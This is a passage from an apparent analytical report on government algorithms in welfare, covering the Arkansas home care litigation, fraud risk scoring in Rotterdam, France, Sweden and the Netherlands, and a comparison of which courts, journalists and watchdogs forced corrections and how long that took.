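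The state's software contractor had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes. In a later report to the state, Fries estimated that this had hurt about 19% of recipients. He did not consider it an error. He told Lecher that the choice between the two versions was a "very, very marginal call", and New York had decided to keep the one that ignored diabetes. But his report called the usual version a "slightly better" match for Arkansas.

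The software also had a second fault, which no one disputed. It did not code cerebral palsy properly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The contractor's president called this "an error on our part". Dobbs may have been among those affected. The department quietly restored her hours during an appeal, at about the time the fault came to light, but never confirmed why.

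In emails that Lecher saw, officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to challenge the cuts. One official eventually wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

### Why officials could not explain the results

De Liban said nurses told people, "It's not me; it's the computer." The head of the responsible division and members of his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

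The algorithm was a flowchart about 20 pages long, and Fries had shown that an expert could follow it by hand. But interRAI had designed it, a contractor had programmed it, and the department had assigned each group's hours without keeping the data behind them. An official who learned to read the flowchart could have explained why Dobbs was in her group, but not why that group should get 32 hours.

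At an appeal hearing, recipients could argue that the nurse had recorded an answer wrongly or that they could not manage on the new hours, but neither they nor the official hearing the appeal could check the calculation. Of 196 people who appealed in one period before the federal ruling, nine won, and most of those were Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds. The low success rate is weak evidence that the results were right, because an appeal was very unlikely to reveal a mistake in the software. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that a successful appeal also left the algorithm unchanged for everyone else.

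### The Ledgerwood case

The federal judge refused in July 2016 to stop the state using the assessment tool, and he dismissed Ledgerwood's claim for lack of standing. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, he ruled partly for Jacobs. He found that the notices had not properly explained the cuts, but rejected her claim that the programme had no ascertainable standards, meaning rules that people could find out and apply. The department began listing which answers had changed since the previous assessment. It restored Dobbs's hours after the ruling, then improved its notices and cut the hours again.

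Legal Aid's lawyers asked for US$151,560 in fees. The judge awarded half, partly because they had not won every claim, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. By then Jacobs had died, and the award went through her estate.

In January 2017, Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court, this time arguing that the department had not given proper notice of the change. Arkansas's Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to give 30 days' notice and let the public comment before adopting a rule. The department had announced in 2015 that it was merging two home care programmes into ARChoices, but its notice did not explain that it was also changing how it decided people's hours. If the notice was inadequate, the rule was invalid, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove that the algorithm had produced any wrong results.

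The judge, Wendell Griffen, temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs and reducing their hours. The plaintiffs said the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order that November. Everyone else remained subject to the algorithm until 14 May 2018, when Griffen ruled that the 2015 notice had been inadequate. He barred the department from using RUGs to set anyone's hours "unless or until" it had properly adopted the rule.

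### The emergency rule

Arkansas law lets an agency skip notice and comment if there is imminent peril to public health, safety or welfare, or if it must comply with federal law. Three days after the ruling, the department submitted an emergency rule that used the same algorithm to a legislative committee, which approved it. The next day the department told Griffen that it was complying with his order.

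At a hearing on 23 May, the official who had signed the justification for the emergency testified that she knew of no facts showing an imminent peril. She also said the state would not lose federal funding for people already in the programme. Griffen called it a "manufactured emergency", blocked the rule and held the department in contempt of court.

The department did have a problem, though. The state court had barred the algorithm. In June a federal Medicaid official told the department that nurses could not go back to setting hours by their own judgement, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

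In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding. The majority reasoned that Griffen's order only required the department to adopt the rule properly, and that the emergency procedure was a lawful way to do so. Chief Justice Kemp (2019), in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood*, dissented with one other justice because he thought the department had deliberately evaded the order. The evidence about the supposed emergency supports him, but the majority was right that the order's wording did not rule out the emergency procedure.

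By then the department had adopted a permanent rule and Griffen's court had lifted its ban. In *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the Supreme Court of Arkansas therefore also dismissed the department's appeal against the 2018 judgment as moot, without deciding whether Griffen had been right.

### The replacement and the 2023 settlement

The state stopped using RUGs after 2018. De Liban's account of the campaign, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, says that a court threw the algorithm out and that the legislature told the state to get rid of it. The account credits press coverage, including a three-part television series, with getting the department to fix errors and legislators to demand a new system. The court had left the department free to adopt the algorithm again, so pressure from legislators probably did more than the ruling to end its use for good. Officials were planning to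 switch to another system before Griffen's final ruling.

The new system was simpler but still used algorithms. De Liban says it classed 30% of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care. The department also cut off or reduced some people's care while their appeals were pending, although they had a constitutional right to keep it until a hearing. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three Disabled Arkansans Obtain Historic Settlement and Program Improvements* (2023) says Legal Aid lawyers warned the department about this at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019.

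Three people sued the officials responsible. Each had been receiving 30 to 33 hours of care a week, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022). In December 2022 a federal appeals court refused the officials qualified immunity, the protection that had defeated the Michigan claimants in *Cahoo*. Unlike those claimants, the Arkansas plaintiffs were losing care they still depended on, and the law on such cuts was clear.

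The department settled in August 2023 for US$460,000 and promised changes to prevent improper cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). The money went to three people for care they lost during their appeals, and none went to the roughly 4,000 people whose hours the first algorithm cut in 2016.

### What a procedural win leaves standing

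A challenge based on notice and comment needs little technical evidence, and if it succeeds, the rule becomes invalid for everyone. The agency must then describe its method in public before using it again, but it can read the objections and adopt the same algorithm anyway. Griffen's ruling did not address whether 32 hours was enough for Dobbs, or whether the department had to test its software.

In Idaho, a court did examine the formula itself. The state used a tool built in-house to calculate annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In July 2011 it changed the tool's variables and their weights, and some budgets fell by as much as 42%. Letters to recipients gave only the new amount, and the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012. It won an injunction that restored the earlier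 level of services, according to Midpage (2015), and made the state publish its formulas.

The lawsuit revealed that Idaho had started with deeply flawed data, thrown most of it away and built the formula on the rest. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, decided on 28 March 2016, Judge Lynn Winmill struck the formula down, holding that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* reports. Both this case and Jacobs's relied on the constitutional right to due process. The Idaho plaintiffs probably got further because they could show that the formula's data was bad, whereas Arkansas had bought a tool backed by published research.

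Idaho could not bring back its formula by publishing a better notice. In a settlement, the state agreed to develop a new system with advice from participants and their families. It also agreed to write a standard for what people must show to get a larger budget, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. Idaho was so slow to replace the formula that the court appointed a special master, an outside expert, in 2024 to speed up the work. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* says that the state has yet to introduce a fair system.

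Neither case stopped other states from using similar tools. Nebraska has since begun using an interRAI assessment for people with developmental disabilities. The switch cut benefits and left hundreds of people desperate for help, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*. One recipient, Nicholas Bessey, has sued with the help of four organisations, including TechTonic Justice, which De Liban now leads. National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* says he wants the court to order an objective assessment that complies with state law and due process; he is not asking for a return to human judgement.

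## Welfare fraud risk scores: what journalists could reconstruct and what followed

People in Arkansas knew that the state had cut their care, and their lawyers could sue to see the flowchart behind the cuts. But people investigated for welfare fraud often don't know that a risk score prompted the investigation, and the score may not count as a decision that a court can review. Outsiders in Europe learned how these scores worked mainly through freedom-of-information requests. Some reporters got a working copy of the model and others got only its results, which limited what each could prove.

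### How a score inherits past suspicion

A fraud model usually learns from records of earlier investigations. Each record describes a person, for example by age, address and income, and has a label showing whether investigators found a problem. The software looks for combinations of characteristics associated with the label "fraud" and uses them to score people nobody has investigated yet. This works only if the earlier investigations fairly represent everyone on benefits.

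Suppose that 20% of a city's welfare recipients have something wrong with their claims, and that the rate is the same for men and women. The city investigates 100 men chosen at random and 100 women named in anonymous tips. If half the tips are right, it finds problems in the claims of 20 men and 50 women. A model trained on these 200 records will treat being a woman as a sign of fraud, although the actual rate of problems is the same for both sexes.

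Checking women more often would not have this effect by itself. If the city had picked 200 women at random, it would have found problems with about 40, which is still 20%. The error comes from selecting men and women in different ways. It can also grow once the scores determine whom the city investigates, because the results of those investigations become training data for the next version.

### Getting hold of Rotterdam's model

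Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them using a model built with the consulting firm Accenture, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some only had to send in documents such as bank statements, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes to see how many people lived there. Small errors could lead to large repayment demands or the loss of benefits.

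Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit investigative newsroom, says it made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries for models of this kind. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over a model that reporters could run. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes almost two years of requests and negotiations. The city first released the code used to train the model, a list of variables, its own performance tests and a handbook for its data scientists. The code showed how the city built the model but not what the model learned, so the reporters kept asking. In autumn 2022 the city agreed to release the trained model as well.

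The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page of charts summarising each variable. The reporters looked at the page's source code and found the individual records behind the charts, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had released the records by accident and asked the reporters to delete them. The reporters kept them for their analysis and decided to delete them after publication.

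Rotterdam's algorithm scored tens of thousands of people, but the score only put someone forward for investigation, and officials decided what happened to the benefits. Feathers (2023) overstates the algorithm's role in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, writing that the city used it to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people.

### Testing the model on invented people

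Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, a series of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. It had 500 trees with up to nine questions each. The software added up their results and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, languages and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

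Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published their findings in March 2023. The reporters had tested the model in two ways, counting anyone in the top tenth of scores as high risk. The first test compared real groups in the training data. It asked whether men and women, for example, were equally likely to be high risk:

P(high risk | woman) = P(high risk | man)

A gap here might have nothing to do with gender itself. If the women in the data were younger and the model gave young people higher scores, women would score higher even if the model ignored gender. For the second test, the reporters therefore made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and ran both through the model. All other characteristics (C) stayed the same:

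P(high risk | woman, C) = P(high risk | man, C)

They did the same with other variables and then with whole profiles, such as a migrant mother.

| Profiles compared | How many times as likely to be high risk |
|---|---|
| Woman, compared with man | 1.25 |
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement, compared with passed 720 days ago | More than 1.5 |
| Poor Dutch on all the language variables, compared with good Dutch | 2.2 |
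| Mother with money problems, compared with a man with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mother, compared with a single Dutch man | More than 5 |

The results for parenthood show why the second test was necessary. In the real records, parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other characteristics that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

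The language results are the strongest evidence of ethnic bias, but they are indirect because the model had no variable for ethnicity. People who spoke a language other than Dutch were over-represented in the high-risk group, though Turkish speakers were under-represented. The model also gave high scores to many people whose language was recorded as "0", a code the city admitted it did not understand.

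The reporters could not show that the model was wrong about any of these groups. The accidentally released records did not include investigation outcomes, so nobody outside the city could check whether high-scoring women had broken the rules less often than men with the same score. Some of the invented people were also unrealistic, such as a person over 60 with a small child.

The training data gave better evidence that the model was unsound. It consisted of 12,707 past investigations (WIRED, reprinted by PS News, 2023), which came from random checks, tips, campaigns aimed at particular groups and cases the model itself had selected. About half the people in the data had broken some rule, compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city investigated at random. Age affected the score more than anything else, and young people scored highest, but only 52 of the investigations involved people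 under 27. A representative sample of that size would have had about 880.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that found a problem, the rate would have risen from 21% to about 32%, and roughly two out of three people selected would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the results for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". The city's figures suggest it did slightly better than that, but the improvement was small for a system that sent investigators into people's homes.

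### Rotterdam had already stopped

The city suspended the model in mid-2021, well over a year before the reporters received it. WIRED reported that Rotterdam's audit office had warned that year that some of the data could produce biased results and that people had no way to tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city says it changed the choice of variables four times, found bias in its own tests and could not remove the bias. It had been slow to look, and admitted that it had not used a script already in the code to check whether the model singled out people by gender, age, district or relationship status.

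The reporting therefore did not stop the system, but it measured the bias that auditors had warned about. Rotterdam accepted the findings and agreed that Dutch language skills were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It told Braun and colleagues that it was working on a more transparent replacement but would not share details.

### France: the old code, then the new

France's family benefits fund, CNAF, scores more than 13 million households every month. In 2021 Lighthouse Reports and the research group AlgorithmWatch requested the source code and received a version with the variable names blacked out. Their appeal failed, as Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* recounts. Two campaign groups, La Quadrature du Net and Changer de Cap, then persuaded France's commission on access to official documents that the fund should release earlier versions. The fund gave La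 Quadrature du Net and the newspaper *Le Monde* complete code for models it had used until 2020. It still withheld most of the variable names in the current model, saying that model was in use.

The French model was much simpler than Rotterdam's. It used logistic regression, which gives each characteristic a fixed weight, adds the weights and converts the total, x, into a score:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

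A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5. The version used from 2014 to 2020 had 33 variables with weights between −0.81 and +0.89. The largest weight multiplied the model's estimated odds of a serious overpayment by e^0.89, or about 2.4. Anyone with the code could work out a score with a calculator.

Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes tests on this version. Nearly nine out of ten households that the fund selected using scores had a score of 0.6 or more, so the reporters treated 0.6 as the approximate threshold. A family with a stable income scored 0.33 on average, and a person who worked and received disability benefits scored 0.66. Some rules looked arbitrary. Someone with a score of 0.52 could cross the threshold because their last email to the fund was three or four months old, then fall back below it a month later.

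The fund had avoided Rotterdam's main mistake by training its models on households it had checked at random. The higher scores of poor people may therefore reflect a real difference in overpayments. Benefits that depend on income require frequent declarations under complicated rules, which gives people more chances to make mistakes. The reporters could not tell from the code whether the scores were accurate for each group, because they had no results for individual households.

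The journalists did get overall results for more than 700,000 investigations since 2019. In 35% of them the household had to repay money, compared with about 15% of random checks in 2016 and 2017. Selecting households by score therefore seems to have found overpayments about twice as often as random selection, although the two figures come from different years. The fund owed the household money in 17% of the investigations, and it cites this as evidence that the checks also help recipients. The fund's director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed that it had never audited any of its models for bias.

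On 15 October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the system, according to Amnesty International's *France* (2024). Ten more had joined by January 2026. The French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, submitted an opinion to the court supporting the claim of discrimination, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

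The case depends partly on whether a score counts as a decision. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect people. The fund argues that a human inspector decides whom to check. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), its latest filing in the case, relies on a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a credit score could be such a decision. According to minutes of the fund's ethics committee, which the filing also quotes, inspectors check almost every file in the top 1% of scores. If inspectors work down a ranked list, whom they check depends largely on the ranking.

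On discrimination, the claimants have the fund's internal study of all recipients in 2024. It found that people on several benefits, including those for single parents and for families with disabled children, were over-represented in the top 5% of scores. The fund told the court that the study was unreliable. It also said that the scoring was bound "by construction" to select low-income households more often than wealthier ones, though it selected households with no income less often.

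In January 2026 the fund introduced a new model and published its code. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) says that the model leaves out nationality, gender, address and people's contacts with the fund, which removes oddities such as the email rule. The model still uses income, because the fund considers this unavoidable. According to La Quadrature du Net, the internal study also covered the new model and found the same groups over-represented.

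The fund also says that scores account for less than 1% of its checks, but most of its 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic comparisons of data. Scores prompted about 163,000, or 6.5%, of the 2.5 million checks that inspectors carried out. Lighthouse Reports said in 2023 that scores prompted seven in ten of the most intrusive investigations, in which inspectors can visit homes and question neighbours.

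After the new code was published, the claimants still did not have the version in use when they sued. La Quadrature du Net requested that version on 28 January 2026 and had received no reply when it filed its observations. It expected a public hearing that spring.

### Sweden: the results without the model

Reporters in Sweden never obtained the model they were investigating. The Social Insurance Agency had used a machine-learning model since 2013 to select people for checks, including parents claiming benefit for days spent at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports first asked about it in October 2021. According to Lighthouse Reports, the agency rejected nearly all of dozens of requests over the next three years, and the reporters went to court twice.

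Instead, with the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*, they obtained unpublished data on thousands of applicants whom the model had flagged. Computer Weekly reports that the data was available in a usable form only because a government inspectorate had requested it earlier. Unlike the Rotterdam records, it included what investigators had found, so the reporters could study the model's mistakes as well as whom it flagged.

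They used six measures of fairness. One compares how often the model flags each group. Another compares the share of flagged people in each group who had broken the rules, and a third compares how often the model flags people in each group who had done nothing wrong. If groups differ in how often they break the rules, an imperfect model generally cannot treat them equally on every measure, so a poor result on one measure proves little. In Sweden, several measures showed the same pattern. The model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees, and was poor at finding men and rich people who had cheated.

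A high score could have serious consequences. According to Amnesty International, some cases went to ordinary caseworkers, who allowed for honest mistakes, while others went to a control department that dealt with suspected crime. Amnesty called for an end to the system when the findings came out in November 2024. A year later, according to Computer Weekly, the agency had stopped using the model during an investigation by Sweden's data protection authority. The authority could order changes, so its investigation may have influenced the agency more than the publicity did.

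### Dutch student grants: the evidence in lawyers' files

Dutch students who live away from their parents used to get a larger grant than those at home. From 2012, DUO, the government agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to decide whose address to check. Students got a higher risk score if they were young, attended vocational college or lived close to their parents. Officials had chosen these criteria from experience, so the profile was a rule people could read rather than a model learned from data.

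In 2023 journalists from the investigative platform Investico, the broadcaster NOS and a higher education news agency asked lawyers about their clients in these cases. Nearly all the students had a migrant background. This was weak evidence on its own, since students who hire a lawyer may differ from the rest, but it led the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, to suspend the profile that June and order an investigation.

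The investigation confirmed indirect discrimination. The profile did not use ethnicity, but students from migrant families more often met its criteria, for example because more of them attended vocational colleges. Dijkgraaf apologised in March 2024. That November the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. It cancelled their fines and the demands to repay their grants without asking who had really lived at home, because it considered evidence from discriminatory checks unlawful. Unlike many of the childcare parents, the students did not have to prove their innocence, and some who had cheated presumably got their money back too.

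### SyRI: a system the court never saw

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined data from many public bodies to flag people in selected neighbourhoods for possible benefit or tax fraud. A campaign group called Bij Voorbaat Verdacht ("suspected from the outset") asked for the system's criteria. AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens* reports that the social affairs ministry refused, arguing that potential lawbreakers would learn which data to pay attention to.

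Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued. They argued that SyRI might be using self-learning software, while the state said it used a simple decision tree. The state did not give the judges the risk model or its indicators either, so the court could not tell who was right.

On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled for the claimants. It held that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because it allowed a serious intrusion without enough transparency or safeguards. People who did not know they had been flagged could not defend themselves, and because of the state's secrecy the court could not verify that the system avoided discrimination. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI.

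A court can make such a ruling without examining code or statistics, but the ruling then leaves open whether SyRI was biased and how accurate it was, and nobody has established either publicly. The judgment also covered only the law behind SyRI, so Rotterdam could keep using its own model for more than another year.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, Smart Check, after seeing others fail. It was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look before the city paid anything, so that a mistake would not leave someone with years of debt. The model used 15 variables and left out gender, nationality and age. The city consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

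Omitting nationality did not remove the bias. When the city tested the first version on past cases, the model wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. The developers gave some of the training records more weight and others less, which largely evened out the errors in that data. In 2023 the city tried the model on new applications, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

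Amsterdam shelved Smart Check in November 2023 and left the selection to caseworkers. No court or journalist had forced it to. The city published information about the project and later let Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* examine the models and test results for an investigation that appeared in 2025. The pilot cost several hundred thousand euros. But Amsterdam had checked the model's errors on live applications before relying on it, so it could stop without having to find and repay thousands of people.

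## Which actors forced the corrections, and how long they took

Amsterdam's officials shelved Smart Check themselves after a pilot. Once a system was in full use, people outside the agency usually had to force a correction, which often took years. The table gives the main dates for five such systems.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | English exam grades | Michigan fraud findings | Arkansas home care |
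|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | April 2015 (pilot) | 2009 (all-or-nothing rule) | 13 August 2020 | October 2013 | January 2016 |
| First known internal warning | November 2014 | August 2013 | March 2020 | By August 2015 | Date unknown |
| First public exposure | December 2016 | August 2017 | 13 August 2020 | April 2015 | May 2016 |
| Halt | November 2019 | October 2019 | 17 August 2020 | August 2015 | End of 2018 |
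| Official admission | November 2019 | June 2019 (one group), January 2021 (all) | 17 August 2020 | December 2016 | Individual errors only |
| First general repayment | 2020 | December 2019 | 17 August 2020 (new grades) | By August 2017 | None |
| Anyone held responsible | Two officials found corrupt, March 2026 | Junior minister resigned, December 2019; cabinet, January 2021 | Two senior officials left, August 2020 | Director moved, January 2017 | Nobody |

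The Dutch column starts in 2009 because the tax authority adopted the all-or-nothing rule that year, four years before it began using the risk model.

| | Launch to halt | Exposure to halt | Halt to first repayment | Time in use after officials had advice or evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 4 years 7 months | 2 years 11 months | 5 to 13 months | 4 years 7 months |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About 10 years | 2 years 2 months | 2 months | 6 years 2 months |
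| English exam grades | 4 days | 4 days | None | 4 days |
| Michigan fraud findings | 22 months | 4 months | Up to 2 years | Unknown |
| Arkansas home care | About 3 years | About 2 years 7 months | No repayment | About 2 years 2 months |

Throughout its operation, Robodebt conflicted with legal advice that the government already held. The advice was about four months old when the pilot began and almost five years old when averaging stopped. Most of the damage occurred late in the scheme. In its response to the royal commission, the Australian Government cites 681,292 reviews under the version that began in early 2017, after the first wave of complaints.

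The Dutch figure is less damning than it looks. It runs from August 2013, when, according to the Dutch House of Representatives, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs pointed out that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents. Their warning was about severity, and the country's highest administrative court was upholding the rule at the time. The rule lasted 2 years and 7 months after Sandra Palmen's memo of March 2017. The Arkansas figure runs from October 2016, when the state's lawyer told a court that the software had used the wrong calculation. The department later fixed some errors, so not everyone assessed in that period was affected by them.

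The dates of first repayment make governments look faster than they were. More than four years after the first Dutch payments, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

### Who was decisive in each case

An actor was decisive if the correction would probably not have happened, or would have come much later, without them. Judging this requires estimating what would have happened in their absence, and the evidence for that is better in some cases than in others.

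The evidence is best for Robodebt. In December 2014, August 2018 and September 2019, lawyers told the government that income averaging was unlawful. Officials suppressed the first two opinions. The third came from the Solicitor-General when Deanna Amato's case was already before the Federal Court, and averaging stopped within two months.

The government would not have asked for that third opinion without Madeleine Masterton's earlier test case. When the government's solicitors assessed her chances in March 2019, they recommended getting advice from senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General. Officials still took five months to prepare the request, and the minister did not learn of the answer until five weeks after it arrived (Attorney-General's Department, 2023). In the meantime, another barrister advised that the government had no "properly arguable defence" to Amato's claim.

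Victoria Legal Aid, which brought both cases, was therefore decisive. Without it, the class action filed on the day averaging stopped might have had the same effect, but that case took a year to settle. Court action would probably still have ended averaging, but only after many more people had received false debts.

In the Netherlands, the full-repayment rule ended because the Council of State changed its mind. Parents won compensation because journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions after the tax authority had apologised to a few parents and considered the matter closed. Without them, the Ombudsman's 2017 report would probably have remained an account of a single case. It is less clear whether the judges would have changed course without the publicity. They had upheld full repayment since 2011, and their first milder ruling, in April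 2019, came after about a year of press coverage.

In England, students and parents forced the reversal by making the results impossible for Conservative MPs to defend. Lawyers had prepared claims, but the reversal came before any court could hear them. Scotland's reversal six days earlier also helped, because it showed that teachers' grades could be restored and made it hard for ministers to argue otherwise. Without the protests, appeals based on mock exams might eventually have given most students the same grades, but too late for many to get their university places.

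Michigan's agency faced several pressures before it switched off its automatic findings, and it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. The refunds are easier to attribute, because without federal officials and Congressman Sander Levin, most people who had not appealed would probably have got nothing.

Legal Aid of Arkansas exposed the home care algorithm and got a court to block it temporarily, but the legislators who wanted a new system were probably decisive in permanently ending its use.

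### Courts, journalists and inquiries

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on what ends such systems. It covers 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. It records every factor that seemed to have contributed, so one system can appear under several headings.

| Factor | Number of the 61 systems |
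|---|---|
| The agency's own doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Critical review by an official body | 12 |

These totals are weaker evidence about benefit systems than they seem. Eighteen of the 61 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on police facial recognition. Only 31 of the systems had gone beyond testing into real use.

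The figure for legal action is also misleading, because nine of the 19 cases were city council votes to ban facial recognition or predictive policing. Redden and colleagues found only ten legal challenges, about one for every six systems. Eight had succeeded, one was pending, and in the last the agency gave up before a court could review the system.

Legal action was more common in welfare cases, however. Six of the 19 legal actions concerned welfare systems, and the study includes 12 systems for administering benefits or detecting benefit fraud. If both counts define welfare the same way, legal action played a part in half of the welfare cases, compared with under a third of cases overall.

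The successful challenges rarely depended on whether the software was accurate. The Dutch SyRI case was decided on the right to private life, a Polish system for scoring unemployed people violated constitutional privacy rights, and a system for evaluating teachers in Houston lacked due process. Indiana's lawsuit with its contractor IBM was an exception, because it concerned a welfare system that had not worked as promised. A case is easier to win if it doesn't have to address accuracy, but it may leave nobody with a claim to money.

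Courts can also keep a bad rule going. The Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing rule for eight years, and the tax authority used those rulings to resist a milder policy. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) concludes that the administrative courts knew about the devastating results and ignored them. When claimants lose a test case, the agency can cite the ruling against later claimants.

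The evidence that journalism stopped systems is weaker than the evidence that courts did. Critical or investigative coverage preceded 17 of the 31 cancellations of systems in real use, but the researchers found their examples partly by searching the media, which favours systems that journalists had written about. Australian newspapers and broadcasters covered Robodebt for almost three years before it stopped. Journalism's clearest success is the Dutch student grant profile, which the minister suspended in the same year that journalists asked lawyers about their clients. That minister acted without being forced to, while ministers in the other cases were less willing.

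Journalists helped members of parliament and the people affected to challenge the schemes. They gave members of parliament questions to ask and told people with a debt letter that others had received one too. Without publicity, fewer people would have known there was anything to sue over.

The large inquiries came too late to stop the practices they examined. Australia's royal commission began two years and nine months after averaging ended. The first Dutch inquiry reported 14 months after the court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule, and the second more than four years after. The Australian Senate's 2017 inquiry came in time, but the government ignored its recommendation.

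But inquiries had the most influence on later compensation and accountability. The royal commission's documents made it possible to reopen the Robodebt settlement, and the Dutch cabinet widened its compensation scheme in response to the 2020 report. Inquiries could also establish who had known what, which a court case about one person's debt would not normally do.

Courts therefore rank first at stopping a system that an agency wants to keep. They ended SyRI, Idaho's formula and the Dutch rule, and the approach of a hearing ended income averaging. Legislators and supervisors with power over money come next, then mass protest, which worked once and very quickly. Journalists rank lower only because they generally need one of the others to act. Ombudsmen and inquiries come last. The order differs for repayment and blame, where inquiries and legislators rank ahead of the courts in most cases.

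### Why watchdogs warned early and changed little

Watchdogs were often among the first to notice problems. InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023) reports that a former senior official at the Australian Ombudsman's office told the royal commission that a dramatic rise in complaints had prompted its investigation. The investigation began in January 2017, nearly three years before the robodebt scheme ended.

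Officials misled that investigation, but the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, also removed a passage from the draft report that mentioned the question of whether averaging was legal, despite his own doubts. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes his explanation that his team was concerned but "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view". The royal commission identified at least seven reasons for him to doubt the scheme's legality.

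Saying nothing about legality helped the scheme's defenders, though Glenn seems to have thought it was neutral. Readers of an official investigation into a controversial scheme will assume that the investigators would have mentioned a serious legal problem, so ministers needed only the absence of a finding against them. The commission concluded that the report "did more harm than good" and gave the scheme's supporters a "shield against criticism". Glenn could have said that the departments had failed to show that averaging was lawful, without deciding the question himself. That would have been accurate, and much harder to use in the scheme's defence.

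The Dutch Ombudsman was blunter and recommended compensation for the parents, but ministers still took 28 months to pay them. Being blunt gave the office no more power, but it prevented ministers from citing the report as an endorsement and allowed members of parliament to keep returning to it.

Some watchdogs had stronger powers but did not use them. Australia's information commissioner, who oversees privacy, received A$4.7 million over four years to supervise another expansion of welfare data matching, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The office could have opened a formal investigation and demanded documents, but it preferred to encourage voluntary compliance. This approach can work when an agency has made an honest mistake, but the departments running Robodebt had reasons to hide their mistakes.

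Other watchdogs reported late. The Dutch data protection authority published its findings on the risk model in July 2020, almost two years after the tax authority had stopped using the citizenship indicator. Michigan's Auditor General reported months after the automatic findings had ended, but the report strengthened the case for reviewing those findings.

The watchdogs that got quicker results generally had some leverage. The US Department of Labor had federal funding as leverage in Michigan, and Sweden's data protection authority could order changes. Redden and colleagues give similar examples from policing. Clearview AI stopped offering facial recognition in Canada in response to an investigation by privacy regulators, and a critical report by an inspector general helped end two predictive policing programmes in Los Angeles. In almost every case where an official review contributed to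 a cancellation, there was also critical press coverage.

Rotterdam's audit office is a partial exception, because the city's own tests had also found bias in the fraud model. A recommendation can be enough if the agency has lost confidence in the system. Recommendations are weakest where ministers have promised savings, as they had in Australia.

### How governments bought time

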